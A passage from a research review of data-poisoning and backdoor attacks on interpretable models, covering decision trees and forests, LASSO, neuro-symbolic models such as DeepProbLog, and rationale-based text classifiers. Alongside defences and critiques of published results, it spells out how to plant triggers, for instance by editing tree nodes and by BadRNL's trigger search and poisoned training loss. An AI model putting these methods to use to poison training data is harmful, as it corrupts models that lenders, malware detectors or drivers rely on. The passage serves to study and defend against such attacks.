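- Splitting on t puts the five poisoned records on one side, with impurity 0. The other side has 50 approvals and 50 rejections, with impurity 0.5. The weighted average is (100/105) × 0.5 ≈ 0.476.

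The tree therefore tests u first. The u = 0 branch is still slightly mixed, and a test of t separates it perfectly, so the algorithm adds that test too. The finished tree has three rules:

1. If u = 1, approve.
2. If u = 0 and t = 1, approve.
3. If u = 0 and t = 0, reject.

The second rule is the backdoor. The tree classifies all 100 genuine records correctly and approves anyone with the flag, so its clean accuracy and attack success rate are both 100%.

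A common setting, the minimum leaf size, would have prevented this. If the lender requires at least ten training records in every leaf, the algorithm can't make a leaf for the five flagged ones. The u = 0 branch then isn't split, and because it contains 50 rejections and 5 approvals, the tree rejects flagged applicants. The attacker would now need ten poisoned records, or six if four of the genuine rejected applicants have the flag. However, the limit also blocks genuine rules about small groups. The penalty in CORELS, the rule-list algorithm, works in a similar way, but λ = 0.01 would be too low here because the planted rule corrects 4.8% of the training records and adds a penalty of only 1%.

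Without such a limit, the lender depends on someone reading the tree and objecting to the planted rule, which may look reasonable. Suppose t means "referred by an existing customer". The tree then rejects applicants without a steady income unless a customer referred them, which could easily be the lender's actual policy. The data also seem to support the rule, since the lender appears to have approved all five such applicants. To discover the attack, the reader would have to check the original files and find that those five applications never existed. An attacker who can choose the flag will prefer one like this. The depth test for decision trees would not catch the attack either, because the planted leaf is only two tests deep.

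### Lowering a tree's accuracy

Most published attacks on trees have a cruder aim than a backdoor. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) presents the first poisoning attack designed for trees in which the attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings. It lowers the model's overall accuracy and plants no trigger. The attacker may flip up to k training labels but can't change anything else in the records.

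Attacks on neural networks and linear models often use gradients. The attacker calculates how a small change in a poisoned example would affect the trained model's error, then moves the example in the direction that increases the error. This doesn't work for decision trees, because a tree doesn't change smoothly with its data. Most small changes to an example have no effect, but some change which split is chosen, and then part of the tree changes abruptly.

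The attacker has to search instead, and trying every set of records is as infeasible here as it was for Antidote. A greedy attacker tries flipping each label in turn, retraining the tree each time, then keeps the flip that lowers accuracy most and repeats the process k times. For 5,000 records and 500 flips, that could mean growing 2.5 million trees.

Timber speeds up the greedy search by avoiding most of the retraining. The quality of a split depends only on how many records of each label fall on each side, so flipping one label can affect it in only four ways (a positive or a negative label, on the left or the right). Timber computes these four outcomes for every candidate split and marks the records whose flip would leave the best split unchanged. To test a flip, it follows the record down the tree to the first node where the record isn't marked, and retrains only from there. A faster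 variant tests the flips that are quickest to test first, and accepts the first one that lowers accuracy.

Calzavara and colleagues tested the attack on random forests of 7 to 15 trees, which vote on the answer. With a budget of 10% of the training set, the plain greedy search didn't finish in ten hours on Musk2, a dataset of 6,598 records. Timber took 1 hour 41 minutes, and the quicker variant took 29 minutes. On the smallest dataset, with 569 records, Timber was slightly slower than the greedy search. Timber does exactly the same damage as the greedy search.

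They also compared it with two attacks that ignore the model and choose labels by an entropy score or by clustering. These finished in seconds but did less damage. On Musk2, the better of the two lowered the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.49, compared with 0.39 for Timber and 0.34 for its quicker variant. (F1 combines the share of positives the model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right; 1 is perfect.)

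The table shows Timber's effect on each dataset and how much two defences reduced it. One defence relabels training records whose labels differ from those of most of their nearest neighbours. The other, bagging, trains many models on small subsets of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after attack | F1 before and after attack | F1 with relabelling | F1 with bagging |
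|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.96 → 0.88 | 0.88 → 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.99 → 0.86 | 0.98 → 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.94 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.96 → 0.71 | 0.97 → 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The defences worked best on the breast cancer data, which is so simple that a decision tree with a single test reaches an F1 of 0.95. On the other datasets the damage remained substantial, even though Calzavara and colleagues chose the best settings for each defence.

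The Musk2 result is less alarming than it looks, because anyone who knew roughly how common positive records should be would notice the attack. Only about 15% of the dataset's records are positive, and the attacker flips only positive labels, so a budget of 10% of the training set is enough to flip about two thirds of the positives.

These experiments show that tree-based models are not generally immune to poisoned data. They provide little evidence about backdoors, because ordinary testing would reveal the fall in accuracy from 0.94 to 0.81, which a backdoor avoids. Calzavara and colleagues leave attacks that preserve general accuracy to future work.

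### Hiding a rule in a forest

Huang, Zhao and Huang (2020) had already planted backdoors in trees in *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. Their backdoor is a rule of the form "if these features lie in these ranges, output this class". For example, in a model that classifies handwritten digits, a small white patch near the bottom right of the image makes the model output 8.

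An input with the trigger can follow any path through the tree except those whose tests rule the trigger out, so the attacker has to make all the remaining paths end in the target class. One way is to find each remaining path that ends in the wrong class, take a training record that follows it, write the trigger into the record, give it the target label and add it to the data. The attacker then retrains the tree, checks it and repeats the process until no wrong paths are left.

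The attacker can instead edit the finished tree, inserting two tests that pick out a narrow range of one trigger feature and send inputs in that range to a new leaf with the target label. All other inputs continue as before. A single insertion high in the tree can correct many paths at once. The digit tree had 3,130 wrong paths on average, and fewer than four insertions corrected them. Each planted rule makes the tree at most two tests deeper.

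Huang and colleagues tried 20 random rules on each of six datasets. Retraining and editing both reached a 100% attack success rate on single trees and on forests, and the clean accuracy of the forests fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. When they planted nine rules at once, retraining became less reliable (88.9% on one dataset), but editing still worked every time. The retraining attack needs more access than a data supplier would have, because the attacker adds the poisoned records after each tree in a forest has been given its own random training sample.

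A forest's output is the majority vote of its trees, so the attacker needs to alter only slightly more than half of them. Each altered tree can test for just part of the trigger, such as one pixel of the patch. On its own, such a tree would misclassify clean images in which that pixel is bright. The vote corrects these errors because a clean image rarely satisfies the partial rules in most of the trees at once. Someone could read all 200 trees of the digit model and find only scattered tests of single pixels, though the narrow ranges left by editing might look odd.

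A forest is also harder to read than a single tree. A person can find out which inputs a tree approves by going through its leaves. In a forest, each input reaches one leaf in every tree, so the reader has to consider combinations of leaves. Ten trees with eight leaves each have more than a billion combinations, though many may be impossible because their conditions contradict each other.

Planting a rule takes polynomial time, but Huang and colleagues prove that extracting one is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". They turn each clause into a small tree with three tests. They then add trees that always vote "false", enough of them that the forest outputs "true" only if every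 clause is satisfied. Anyone can read each tree in seconds, but finding out whether the forest ever outputs "true" requires solving the original 3-SAT problem.

The theorem applies when the inspector must consider every combination of leaves. Checking a short list of suspicious combinations is much easier, because each one confines every feature to a range, and the inspector can count how many features of a clean record fall outside their ranges. The practical tests of extraction were closer to this easier case. Huang and colleagues gave their extractor 50 clean inputs and 50 triggered ones, so it had examples of the attack. The extractor then used a general-purpose logic solver to look for changes to at most three features that would send a clean record down a suspicious combination of paths.

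For the digit forest, editing in the backdoor took about half an hour and extracting it took almost nine hours. With the retraining attack, embedding the backdoor took about four hours and extracting it took about six and a half. The rules recovered from edited forests triggered the backdoor every time. Those recovered from retrained forests were less exact, and the worst triggered it on only 52% of inputs.

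Recognising a triggered input was easier than extracting the rule. Huang and colleagues compared the leaves an input reached across the forest with those reached by clean training records that got the same prediction. Triggered inputs were clearly different. Measuring how evenly the trees split their votes also worked well. So even if a forest is too large to inspect as a whole, a program that checks each prediction may still detect an attack when it happens.

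Pruning was a weaker defence. It removes branches that don't improve accuracy on clean records. In the loan tree, it would remove the test of t, which doesn't affect any clean record. But Huang and colleagues found that backdoors edited into forests survived pruning completely because, they explain, the edits tend to sit higher in the tree, above branches that the model needs. Backdoors planted by retraining still worked on at least 88.6% of triggered inputs after pruning.

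Another response to the size of forests is to summarise them. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) presents a method that selects a set of rules from a forest, small enough for people to examine by hand, based on how well the rules predict the data. If the data are clean, a rule that acts only on triggered inputs doesn't improve those predictions, so the summary could easily omit it while the forest still contains it. The problem extends beyond small benchmarks. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) includes attacks on a large tree ensemble for detecting malware.

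### When the selected features are the attacker's

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so you can read it as a list of weights. If the lender codes approval as 1 and rejection as 0 and fits a linear model to the 105 loan records by least squares, the formula u + t fits every record exactly. Anyone who looks at the weights can see that the flag gets as much weight as a steady income.

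With many inputs, people often use LASSO, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of features. In the loan example (with half the mean squared error as the loss), any λ above about 0.04 removes the flag, while u keeps a nonzero weight until λ reaches about 0.23. LASSO therefore protects against these five crude records much as the minimum leaf size does.

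The protection is much weaker against an attacker who designs the poisoned records carefully. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked LASSO in a detector of malicious PDF files. They trained the model on 300 files, each represented by its counts of 114 keywords. Linear models have gradients, so the attack could adjust each poisoned example step by step to increase the retrained model's error. When poisoned examples made up 20% of the data, the error rate rose from 2% to 20%.

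The attack changed the selected keywords much sooner. Xiao and colleagues compared the highest-weighted keywords before and after the attack, using an index that is 1 for identical lists and 0 for the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of 30 keywords out of 114 would share about eight. With less than 5% poisoned data, or roughly 15 files, LASSO's index fell almost to zero.

This failure differs from the one in the loan tree, where the explanation shows the planted rule. Someone who reads the poisoned PDF model sees exactly which keywords it uses, so the explanation is faithful. But the attacker largely determined those keywords, and the list doesn't show this. The attack misleads anyone who takes the keywords as evidence of what malicious files look like, even where the model's answers are right.

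The penalty that makes LASSO readable may even have made it easier to attack. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and keeps more features, was somewhat more robust. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge spreads the weight over many features, so each training example has less influence on which features are selected. They also point out that LASSO's known robustness is to random noise, whereas an attacker pushes the data consistently in one direction.

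Their attack worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the actual training set. But *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that in some LASSO problems, an attacker who can see the data can easily corrupt which features are selected, while one who can't see it almost always fails. In these problems, a few poisoned examples can add one particular irrelevant feature, but the attacker needs the data to find out which one.

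Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, extended such attacks to models that predict numbers such as house prices, loan interest rates and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They adjusted both the features and the target value of each poisoned record. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the median change in a patient's predicted dose under LASSO was 139%, and at 8% it was 75%. Their defence, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model to the records it currently predicts best and ignores the rest. In most experiments, TRIM brought the error to within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. Like Timber, these attacks degrade predictions in general. Jagielski and colleagues note that the same mathematics could be used to target chosen inputs, as a backdoor does, but they didn't test this.

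Recent work on simple models has continued with regression and linear classifiers, as in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) and *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025). A brief search found no poisoning tests from 2025 or 2026 on rule lists or on generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. The nearest result is in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), which reports attacks on individual sparse trees at most four tests deep, a class that includes short rule lists. These attacks altered the inputs to trained models rather than the training data, and lowered the accuracy of most of these trees by at least 60%.

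## Ordinary backdoor attacks on neuro-symbolic models and matched networks

Small decision trees and linear models are fully readable but poorly suited to images. A neuro-symbolic model handles images by using a neural network to turn them into concepts, then applying written rules to those concepts. To test whether the rules weaken a backdoor, Corallo and colleagues poisoned neuro-symbolic models and ordinary networks in the same way and compared the results.

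### Two models that differ in the last step

They used DeepProbLog, but changed the usual addition task. Instead of two handwritten digits, the model receives one image x and a plain whole number c from 0 to 9, called the context. The network outputs a probability p(z | x) for each digit z that the image might show. The program then computes the probability of each sum y:

P(y | x, c) = the total of p(z | x) over all digits z for which z + c = y

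Since c is known, only one digit can produce a given sum. If c is 6, the probability that the sum is 13 is the probability that the image shows a 7. Training compares the sum with its label and adjusts the network but not the program.

The comparison network has the same encoder, inputs, data and training procedure as the DeepProbLog model. Its last step is a fully connected layer that takes the encoder's features and c and outputs the answer directly. Any difference in attack success rate (ASR) must therefore come from the last step. The fully connected layer can learn any relationship between the image, c and the answer, whereas in DeepProbLog the image affects the answer only through the ten digit probabilities.

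The first of the three other tasks is to multiply the digit by c. In the second, the model identifies a piece of clothing in a photograph, given the type of a second item. The program allows only answers that suit the same season as the second item and are worn on a different part of the body. In the third, a driving task, the network detects 21 yes-or-no concepts in a traffic scene, and the program derives one of four actions from them (forward, stop, left or right).

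Corallo and colleagues tried four triggers: the BadNets patch, a slight warp of the image (WaNet), a faint change to some of its frequencies (FTrojan) and a blended-in reflection (ReFool). They gave 10% of the training examples a trigger and a false label, and averaged each result over five runs. The attacker could not alter c or the program. In the targeted attacks, every poisoned example had the same label. In the untargeted attacks, they changed each poisoned example's label to the next one up and counted any wrong answer as a success.

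Under the published definition, the targeted attack success rate (ASR) counts only inputs that the backdoored model answers correctly without the trigger, and excludes those whose correct answer is already the target. The published arithmetic results seem to include these excluded inputs. FTrojan failed to plant a backdoor in either arithmetic task, yet its targeted ASR is 19% for the product 0, 10% for the sum 9 and 6% for the sum 13. These rates are almost exactly the shares of inputs for which those answers are correct, so a model with no backdoor would score the same if those inputs were counted.

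### Results for fixed targets

The table shows the targeted BadNets results, with the ordinary network first in each pair. The last column is explained below.

| Task | Target | Clean accuracy, network / DeepProbLog | ASR, network / DeepProbLog | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 98.4% / 98.7% | 99.9% / 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Addition | 9 | 98.4% / 98.7% | 99.8% / 9.8% | 10.5% |
| Addition | 13 | 98.2% / 98.6% | 99.9% / 10.1% | 10.5% |
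| Multiplication | 0 | 98.4% / 98.8% | 99.9% / 99.9% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 1 | 98.5% / 98.8% | 80.1% / 8.2% | 10.3% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 98.3% / 98.7% | 59.9% / 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 98.4% / 98.7% | 80.7% / 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Multiplication | 81 | 98.5% / 98.6% | 80.1% / 7.3% | 10.0% |
| Clothing | Bag | 92.5% / 92.7% | 99.9% / 81.6% | 81.2% |
| Clothing | Trousers | 92.5% / 92.8% | 99.9% / 81.5% | 81.0% |
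| Clothing | Ankle boot | 92.4% / 93.1% | 99.9% / 56.7% | 56.6% |
| Clothing | T-shirt | 92.5% / 92.7% | 99.4% / 58.8% | 60.5% |
| Driving | Forward | 83.0% / 83.4% | 97.9% / 97.3% | 100% |
| Driving | Stop | 82.5% / 83.3% | 97.9% / 98.4% | 100% |
| Driving | No action | 83.3% / 83.4% | 99.6% / 99.3% | 100% |
| Driving | Forward and stop | 83.4% / 82.9% | 99.7% / 0% | 0% |

Both models had nearly the same clean accuracy, close to that of unpoisoned models, so ordinary testing would not reveal either backdoor. The logic made a large difference in the arithmetic task and a moderate one in the clothing task. In the driving task, it made no real difference unless the attacker wanted the car to go forward and stop at the same time.

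The warp and the reflection produced the same pattern in arithmetic. They succeeded 80% to 95% of the time on the ordinary network and at most 10% of the time on DeepProbLog, except for the product 0, where they reached 96% and 91%. The results behind the ordinary network's lower BadNets scores in multiplication varied widely between runs, so a score of 80% could mean that the attack worked in four runs and failed completely in the fifth.

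### Reachability

To explain why the target matters so much, Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of a target answer yₜ:

R(yₜ) = max over z of Pr[K(z, c) = yₜ], with c drawn from π

Here K(z, c) is the answer the program derives from concept z and context c. The distribution π gives each context's frequency among the test inputs that count towards the ASR, which are those that the backdoored model answers correctly without the trigger and whose correct answer isn't yₜ. So R(yₜ) is the share of these inputs that would get the target answer if the trigger always produced the one concept that suits the attacker best.

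In a hypothetical case with a target sum of 13, all 100 combinations of a digit and a context are equally common, and the model answers them all correctly without the trigger.

1. Six combinations already add up to 13 (4 + 9, 5 + 8 and so on up to 9 + 4), which leaves 94.
2. Suppose the trigger makes the network see a 7, whatever the image shows. The program then outputs 13 only when c is 6.
3. Of the 94 combinations, nine have c = 6, so the attack succeeds on 9/94, or 9.6%, of the inputs.
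4. Seeing a 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 instead gives the same 9.6%, because each of these digits also needs one particular context. Seeing a 3 or less never works, because c would have to be at least 10.

R(13) is therefore 9.6% in this idealised case, compared with a reported 10.5% on the real test data. For some contexts, no trigger in the image can produce the target sum. When c is 3, for example, the possible sums run from 3 to 12, so 13 is impossible. The sum 0 is possible only when c is 0.

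The same conflict arises in training. A poisoned example with c = 6 and the label 13 pushes the network to classify the triggered image as a 7, while one with c = 5 pushes it toward an 8. When c = 3, no digit gives a sum of 13. The ordinary network doesn't have this conflict, because its last layer can learn to output 13 whenever the trigger is present.

In multiplication, a trigger that makes the network classify a digit as 0 produces the product 0 in every context, so R(0) is 100%. The product 24 needs 3 × 8 or 4 × 6, so each useful digit works with only one context. No two digits multiply to 13, so R(13) is 0%. The clothing task has looser rules, which allow a T-shirt as the answer when the second item is trousers, sandals, sneakers or a bag. The attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time with those items and never with any other. The driving task has no separate context, because all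 21 concepts come from the image that the attacker alters. R is therefore 100% if any combination of concepts leads to the target, and 0% otherwise.

A defender who knows how common each context is can use reachability to estimate the risk before an attack. Corallo and colleagues derive ASR ≤ R by assuming that the trigger always produces the same concept, and the measured rates stay close to or below this limit. An attacker who doesn't know how common each context is can assume they are equally common, but the resulting estimate isn't an upper limit. It gives 40% for the T-shirt, where BadNets reached 58.8%. High reachability doesn't guarantee success, since the warp succeeded only 47% to 59% of the time on the three possible driving targets.

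Corallo and colleagues conclude that neuro-symbolic models are more robust on average. But the attacker chooses the target, so the average matters less than how easily the attacker can force the most vulnerable useful answer. In the multiplication task, the attacker can force a 0 almost every time. In the driving task, the logic blocks a contradictory command that would be of little use to an attacker, but does almost nothing to stop the trigger from making the car go forward.

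### When any wrong answer will do

A low targeted ASR doesn't mean the trigger is harmless. If it makes the network classify every triggered image as a 7, the sum is rarely 13, but it is wrong whenever the image isn't a 7. Corallo and colleagues also plotted the encoder's features. In DeepProbLog, triggered images formed a separate cluster at a poisoning rate of only 1%, when the ASR was still at the level of a clean model. So the encoder had learned the trigger, and the program only limited which answers the trigger could produce.

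In the untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counts as a success, most of the protection disappeared. Each cell shows the ASR on the ordinary network, then on DeepProbLog.

| Task | BadNets | WaNet | ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 98.4% / 92.6% | 55.6% / 86.4% | 82.0% / 83.2% |
| Multiplication | 79.8% / 51.6% | 83.3% / 0.6% | 91.2% / 12.7% |
| Clothing | 99.7% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 73.8% | 97.6% / 76.3% |
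| Driving | 94.6% / 95.7% | 44.1% / 42.9% | 83.2% / 81.5% |

On the addition task, these attacks label each poisoned example one higher than the correct sum. The network can fit nearly all of these labels by classifying each triggered digit as the next one up, because raising a digit by 1 raises the sum by 1, whatever it is added to. The errors matched this pattern, with most predictions one too high. The warp attack even worked better on DeepProbLog than on the ordinary network.

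Multiplication is the exception. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to its large number of possible answers, but the arithmetic suggests a more specific reason. If the correct product is z × c, the attacker's label is z × c + 1, which is a multiple of c only when c is 1. In the other nine contexts no digit gives that label, so the untargeted attack faces much the same obstacle as the targeted one. An attacker could avoid this by labelling each example with the next digit times c.

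### Right answers from wrong concepts

Reasoning shortcuts, in which a model follows its rules with the wrong concepts, arise even without an attacker. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the model reports a red light whenever it sees either one, it decides when to stop with perfect accuracy. But when it stops for a pedestrian, it gives a red light as the reason. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone adds a rule that the car may proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians.

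Training on final answers alone may not be enough to rule this out. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which let a model swap the digits 1 and 2 and still satisfy every constraint. This could happen if the two digits appeared only together in the training sums, since 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 are equal. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another shortcut, in which a model satisfies a rule of the form "if P then Q" by never predicting P, so it need not learn Q.

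A backdoor in DeepProbLog likewise corrupts the concepts and leaves the rules intact, but the corruption appears only when the trigger is present, and the final answer is then usually wrong too. Corallo and colleagues suggest that attackers could exploit shortcuts, though their experiments don't test this. Their addition task allows few shortcuts because the label and c together determine the digit. The driving task allows far more because it has 21 concepts but labels for only four actions.

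Shortcuts would also make a backdoor harder to notice in a model's explanations. If the red-light concept is often wrong on ordinary images, an error on a triggered image gives little reason to suspect an attack. One remedy for shortcuts is to give the model a few labelled examples of each concept and have it compare new inputs with them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) found that this significantly improved the learned concepts, including on a real driving dataset, but did not set out to test it against poisoning.

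### Five bachelor's theses from Delft

In June 2025, five students at Delft University of Technology wrote bachelor's theses on backdoors in neuro-symbolic models. The theses are weak evidence because most of the experiments used a single random seed or a few runs, and because one supervisor, Andrea Agiollo, is also an author of the main study.

The two theses on addition got different results from that study. Langeveld (2025), in *The Effect of Adverserial Attacks on Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, attacked DeepProbLog with BadNets on the original task with two images. After tuning the attack, Langeveld reached an ASR of 100% with a clean accuracy of 92%, whereas Corallo and colleagues got an ASR of about 10% for fixed sums. The results differ because of the labels. Langeveld's attack makes the model classify a triggered digit as 0 and adjusts the sum to match, so a triggered 1 plus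 a 4 gets the label 4. This label is consistent with the rules whatever the other digit is.

Guranda (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks*, ran a similar attack on Logic Tensor Networks, which score how true each rule is from 0 to 1 and train the network to maximise those scores. The attack aimed to make the model treat a digit with the trigger as a 1. With a six-pixel square in the corner of one image, the attack success rate was 93% and accuracy on the sums was 98%. With a four-pixel square, the attack success rate was 12% in the corner and 89% in the centre.

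When both images carried the trigger, Guranda's ASR fell to 0%, but this overstates the protection because the attack counted as successful only if the model classified each triggered digit as a 1. In one such setting, the model still gave the attacker's sum of 2 in 45% of cases, so it had partly learned the attack, but with digits other than 1. With two-digit numbers, several corner triggers reached a 100% ASR but reduced accuracy to 0.3%, which any user would notice.

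In *How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, Chiru (2025) compared poisoning on two tasks, addition and finding the remainder when one digit is divided by another. Poisoning with correct labels reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 15% on remainders and had almost no effect on addition. With false labels, the ASR rose to about 75% on remainders but stayed low on addition. The thesis gives conflicting accounts of how this affected clean accuracy.

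The last two theses tested Semantic Loss, which adds a penalty during training when a network's outputs break the rules. Unlike DeepProbLog's program, the penalty discourages such outputs but does not prevent them. Becerra Merodio (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned a model that labels photographs of faces with 40 attributes, so that the trigger made it report a moustache. The ASR was 98.82% without rules and 68.13% with 50 rules, including rules that people with moustaches are male and have facial hair. With 48 rules that did not involve moustaches, the ASR was 99.47%.

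Increasing the penalty's weight tenfold, to 2, cut the ASR to 9.40%, but the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on present and absent attributes) fell from about 77% to 63.15%. The attack changed only the moustache label. An attacker who also changed the sex and beard labels to match could have made the poisoned faces consistent with those rules.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats* (Hamar, 2025) tests an attack whose trigger is a warp and whose target is an imaginary animal with flippers, hooves and the ability to fly. About 500 rules extracted automatically from the data did little to stop the attack. A set of about 300 that Hamar had filtered and checked by hand clearly reduced its success, though less at higher poisoning rates.

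The theses largely agree with Corallo and colleagues that rules help when they conflict with the attacker's goal, and that a network can learn a backdoor that fits the rules. Langeveld and Guranda add that attackers can get around the limit on fixed sums by targeting a digit instead. Langeveld also proposed detecting backdoors by calculating an upper bound on a model's risk of reasoning shortcuts, but the results offer little support for this. On addition, the bound was 5.6085 for the tuned clean model and 5.6074 for the tuned backdoored one.

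### Constraint or readability

In these experiments, nobody read a model's concepts or explanations to catch an attack. DeepProbLog resisted fixed sums because its program could not produce them in most contexts, and it would have resisted them just as well if the program had been unreadable machine code. The program in the driving task was just as open to inspection, but the attacks succeeded. A simple filter on the ordinary network's output could also have blocked "forward and stop". The resistance of rationale models to some ordinary attacks also does not depend on a person reading anything.

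The rules were readable statements about animals, so Hamar could check and correct them by hand, and the corrected rules worked better. But this improved the constraints before training, which is different from finding a backdoor afterwards.

As with the bird classifier, someone who compares the concepts with the image might still notice an attack that the rules don't block, unless the attacker designs the trigger around the concept layer. For example, DeepProbLog could display "7 + 6 = 13" beside an image of a 4, while the ordinary network would show only the 13.

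## Backdoors in text classifiers that select their own evidence

In DeepProbLog, hand-written rules limit which answers a trigger can produce. A rationale model instead limits which words can affect the answer: one network, the generator, selects words from the text, and a second, the predictor, receives only those words. Unlike DeepProbLog's rules, the generator's selection is learned during training, so an attacker may be able to teach it to select the trigger.

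In *Backdooring Rationalization*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first backdoor attack on rationale models. They assume an attacker who knows the model's architecture, controls its training and then publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face.

### Attacks that ignore the generator

An ordinary attack such as BadNets only indirectly encourages the generator to select the trigger, since selecting it helps the predictor fit the false labels.

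Kong and colleagues tested BadNets and Cbat, two attacks that ignore the generator. Their main results are for two of their five datasets, FEVER and MultiRC. In FEVER, the model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. In MultiRC, it decides whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right. The generator selects either single words or whole sentences, and the trigger is a few words or a short sentence to match. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for models built on a GRU, a small recurrent network. The last column is for BadRNL, Kong and colleagues' tailored attack.

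| Dataset and trigger | Clean model | BadNets | Cbat | BadRNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, words | 7.57% | 47.07% | 61.23% | 100% |
| FEVER, sentence | 26.87% | 51.39% | 61.81% | 100% |
| MultiRC, words | 64.19% | 84.00% | 89.11% | 100% |
| MultiRC, sentence | 75.04% | 87.93% | 91.10% | 100% |

Both ordinary attacks worked about half the time on FEVER, so Kong and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that these attacks fail. Their explanation is that the generator filters out triggers that don't fit the text. The attacks also made the model's rationales less like human-annotated ones. With word triggers on FEVER, BadNets lowered the overlap between the two from 42.33% to 33.76% (measured by F1). A user with some annotated texts could notice this drop without seeing the trigger.

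The MultiRC rates look much higher, but the clean model already gave the target answer for 64% to 75% of triggered inputs. A better measure is the share of the remaining inputs that each attack switched to the target answer. For BadNets, this share is roughly 34% to 43% on FEVER and 52% to 55% on MultiRC. For Cbat, it is roughly 48% to 58% on FEVER and 64% to 70% on MultiRC. The models therefore partly resisted these two attacks on both datasets, but less so on MultiRC. BadRNL's 100% is also less impressive on MultiRC, because it had only 25 to 36 points left to gain.

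Kong and colleagues suggest that something about MultiRC makes models vulnerable even without a backdoor. Their tests support this. Defences cut the clean model's rate to between 11% and 31% while lowering its accuracy by at most 3.3 points, so the trigger text was probably swaying a model that nobody had poisoned. The model was also weak, with an accuracy of about 60%. Always giving the more common answer scores 54.8% on the version of MultiRC used in an earlier study of rationale models.

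### Does the filter deserve the credit?

To show that the generator causes the resistance, an experimenter would poison a matching classifier that reads the whole text, as Corallo and colleagues did for neuro-symbolic models. The main results of *Backdooring Rationalization* include no such classifier. Kong and colleagues instead compare their results with the high success rates "typically seen in other contexts".

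In *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) poisoned 15% of the training texts in one class and got attack success rates of 90% to 100% on four datasets. But they used BERT, a much larger network pretrained on a great deal of text, and tasks such as sentiment and news topic classification, on which it was 81% to 94% accurate. A GRU that is only 69% accurate on FEVER might learn a trigger poorly even without a generator in front of it.

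The choice of attack may matter too. *Exploring Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Language Models* (2024) introduces Cbat as a clean-label attack. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (Gupta, 2023) reports that such attacks can need ten times as many poisoned examples as attacks with false labels.

The best-matched comparison involves no poisoning. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) built rationale models and a full-text classifier on the same BERT network, then added a misleading sentence to each test input, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review. On beer reviews, the full-text classifier lost 34.3 points of accuracy, while two rationale models lost about 6 each. On FEVER, the full-text classifier lost 12.8 points and the rationale models lost 5.2 and 7.6.

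On hotel reviews, the result was reversed. The full-text classifier lost 20.2 points, while the rationale models lost 34.8 and 43.2. The task was to judge cleanliness, and the added sentences included "My car is dirty". One rationale model selected "dirty" or "clean" from such a sentence 98.5% of the time, but "old" or "new" only half the time. The generator selects words that look relevant to the label and can't detect that "dirty" describes a car. Selecting words this way protects against irrelevant triggers, but an attacker can choose a relevant one.

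### A trigger the generator will select

BadRNL attacks the generator and the predictor together.

1. The attacker trains a clean rationale model and uses its gradients to search for a trigger that the generator selects and that pushes the predictor towards a wrong answer.
2. The attacker inserts the trigger just before the first passage that human annotators marked as the true rationale. Training favours unbroken selections, so words next to the rationale are more likely to be selected.
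3. In each poisoned example, the attacker changes the label to the target class and adds the trigger to the annotated rationale.
4. An extra term in the training loss teaches the generator to reproduce these annotations.
5. Training starts with the poisoned examples. They are easy to learn, because one fixed trigger always goes with one label, and the model then moves on to the clean examples.

For a text x with annotated rationale z and label y, the loss is L_RAT(G(x), z) + L_CLS(P(z), y). The first term penalises the generator G when its selection differs from z, and the second penalises the predictor P when it misclassifies z. Poisoned examples use the same formula with falsified z and y, and a weight α sets how much they count. Because the predictor is trained on z rather than on the generator's selection, its poisoned inputs always contain the trigger, even while the generator is still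 learning to select it.

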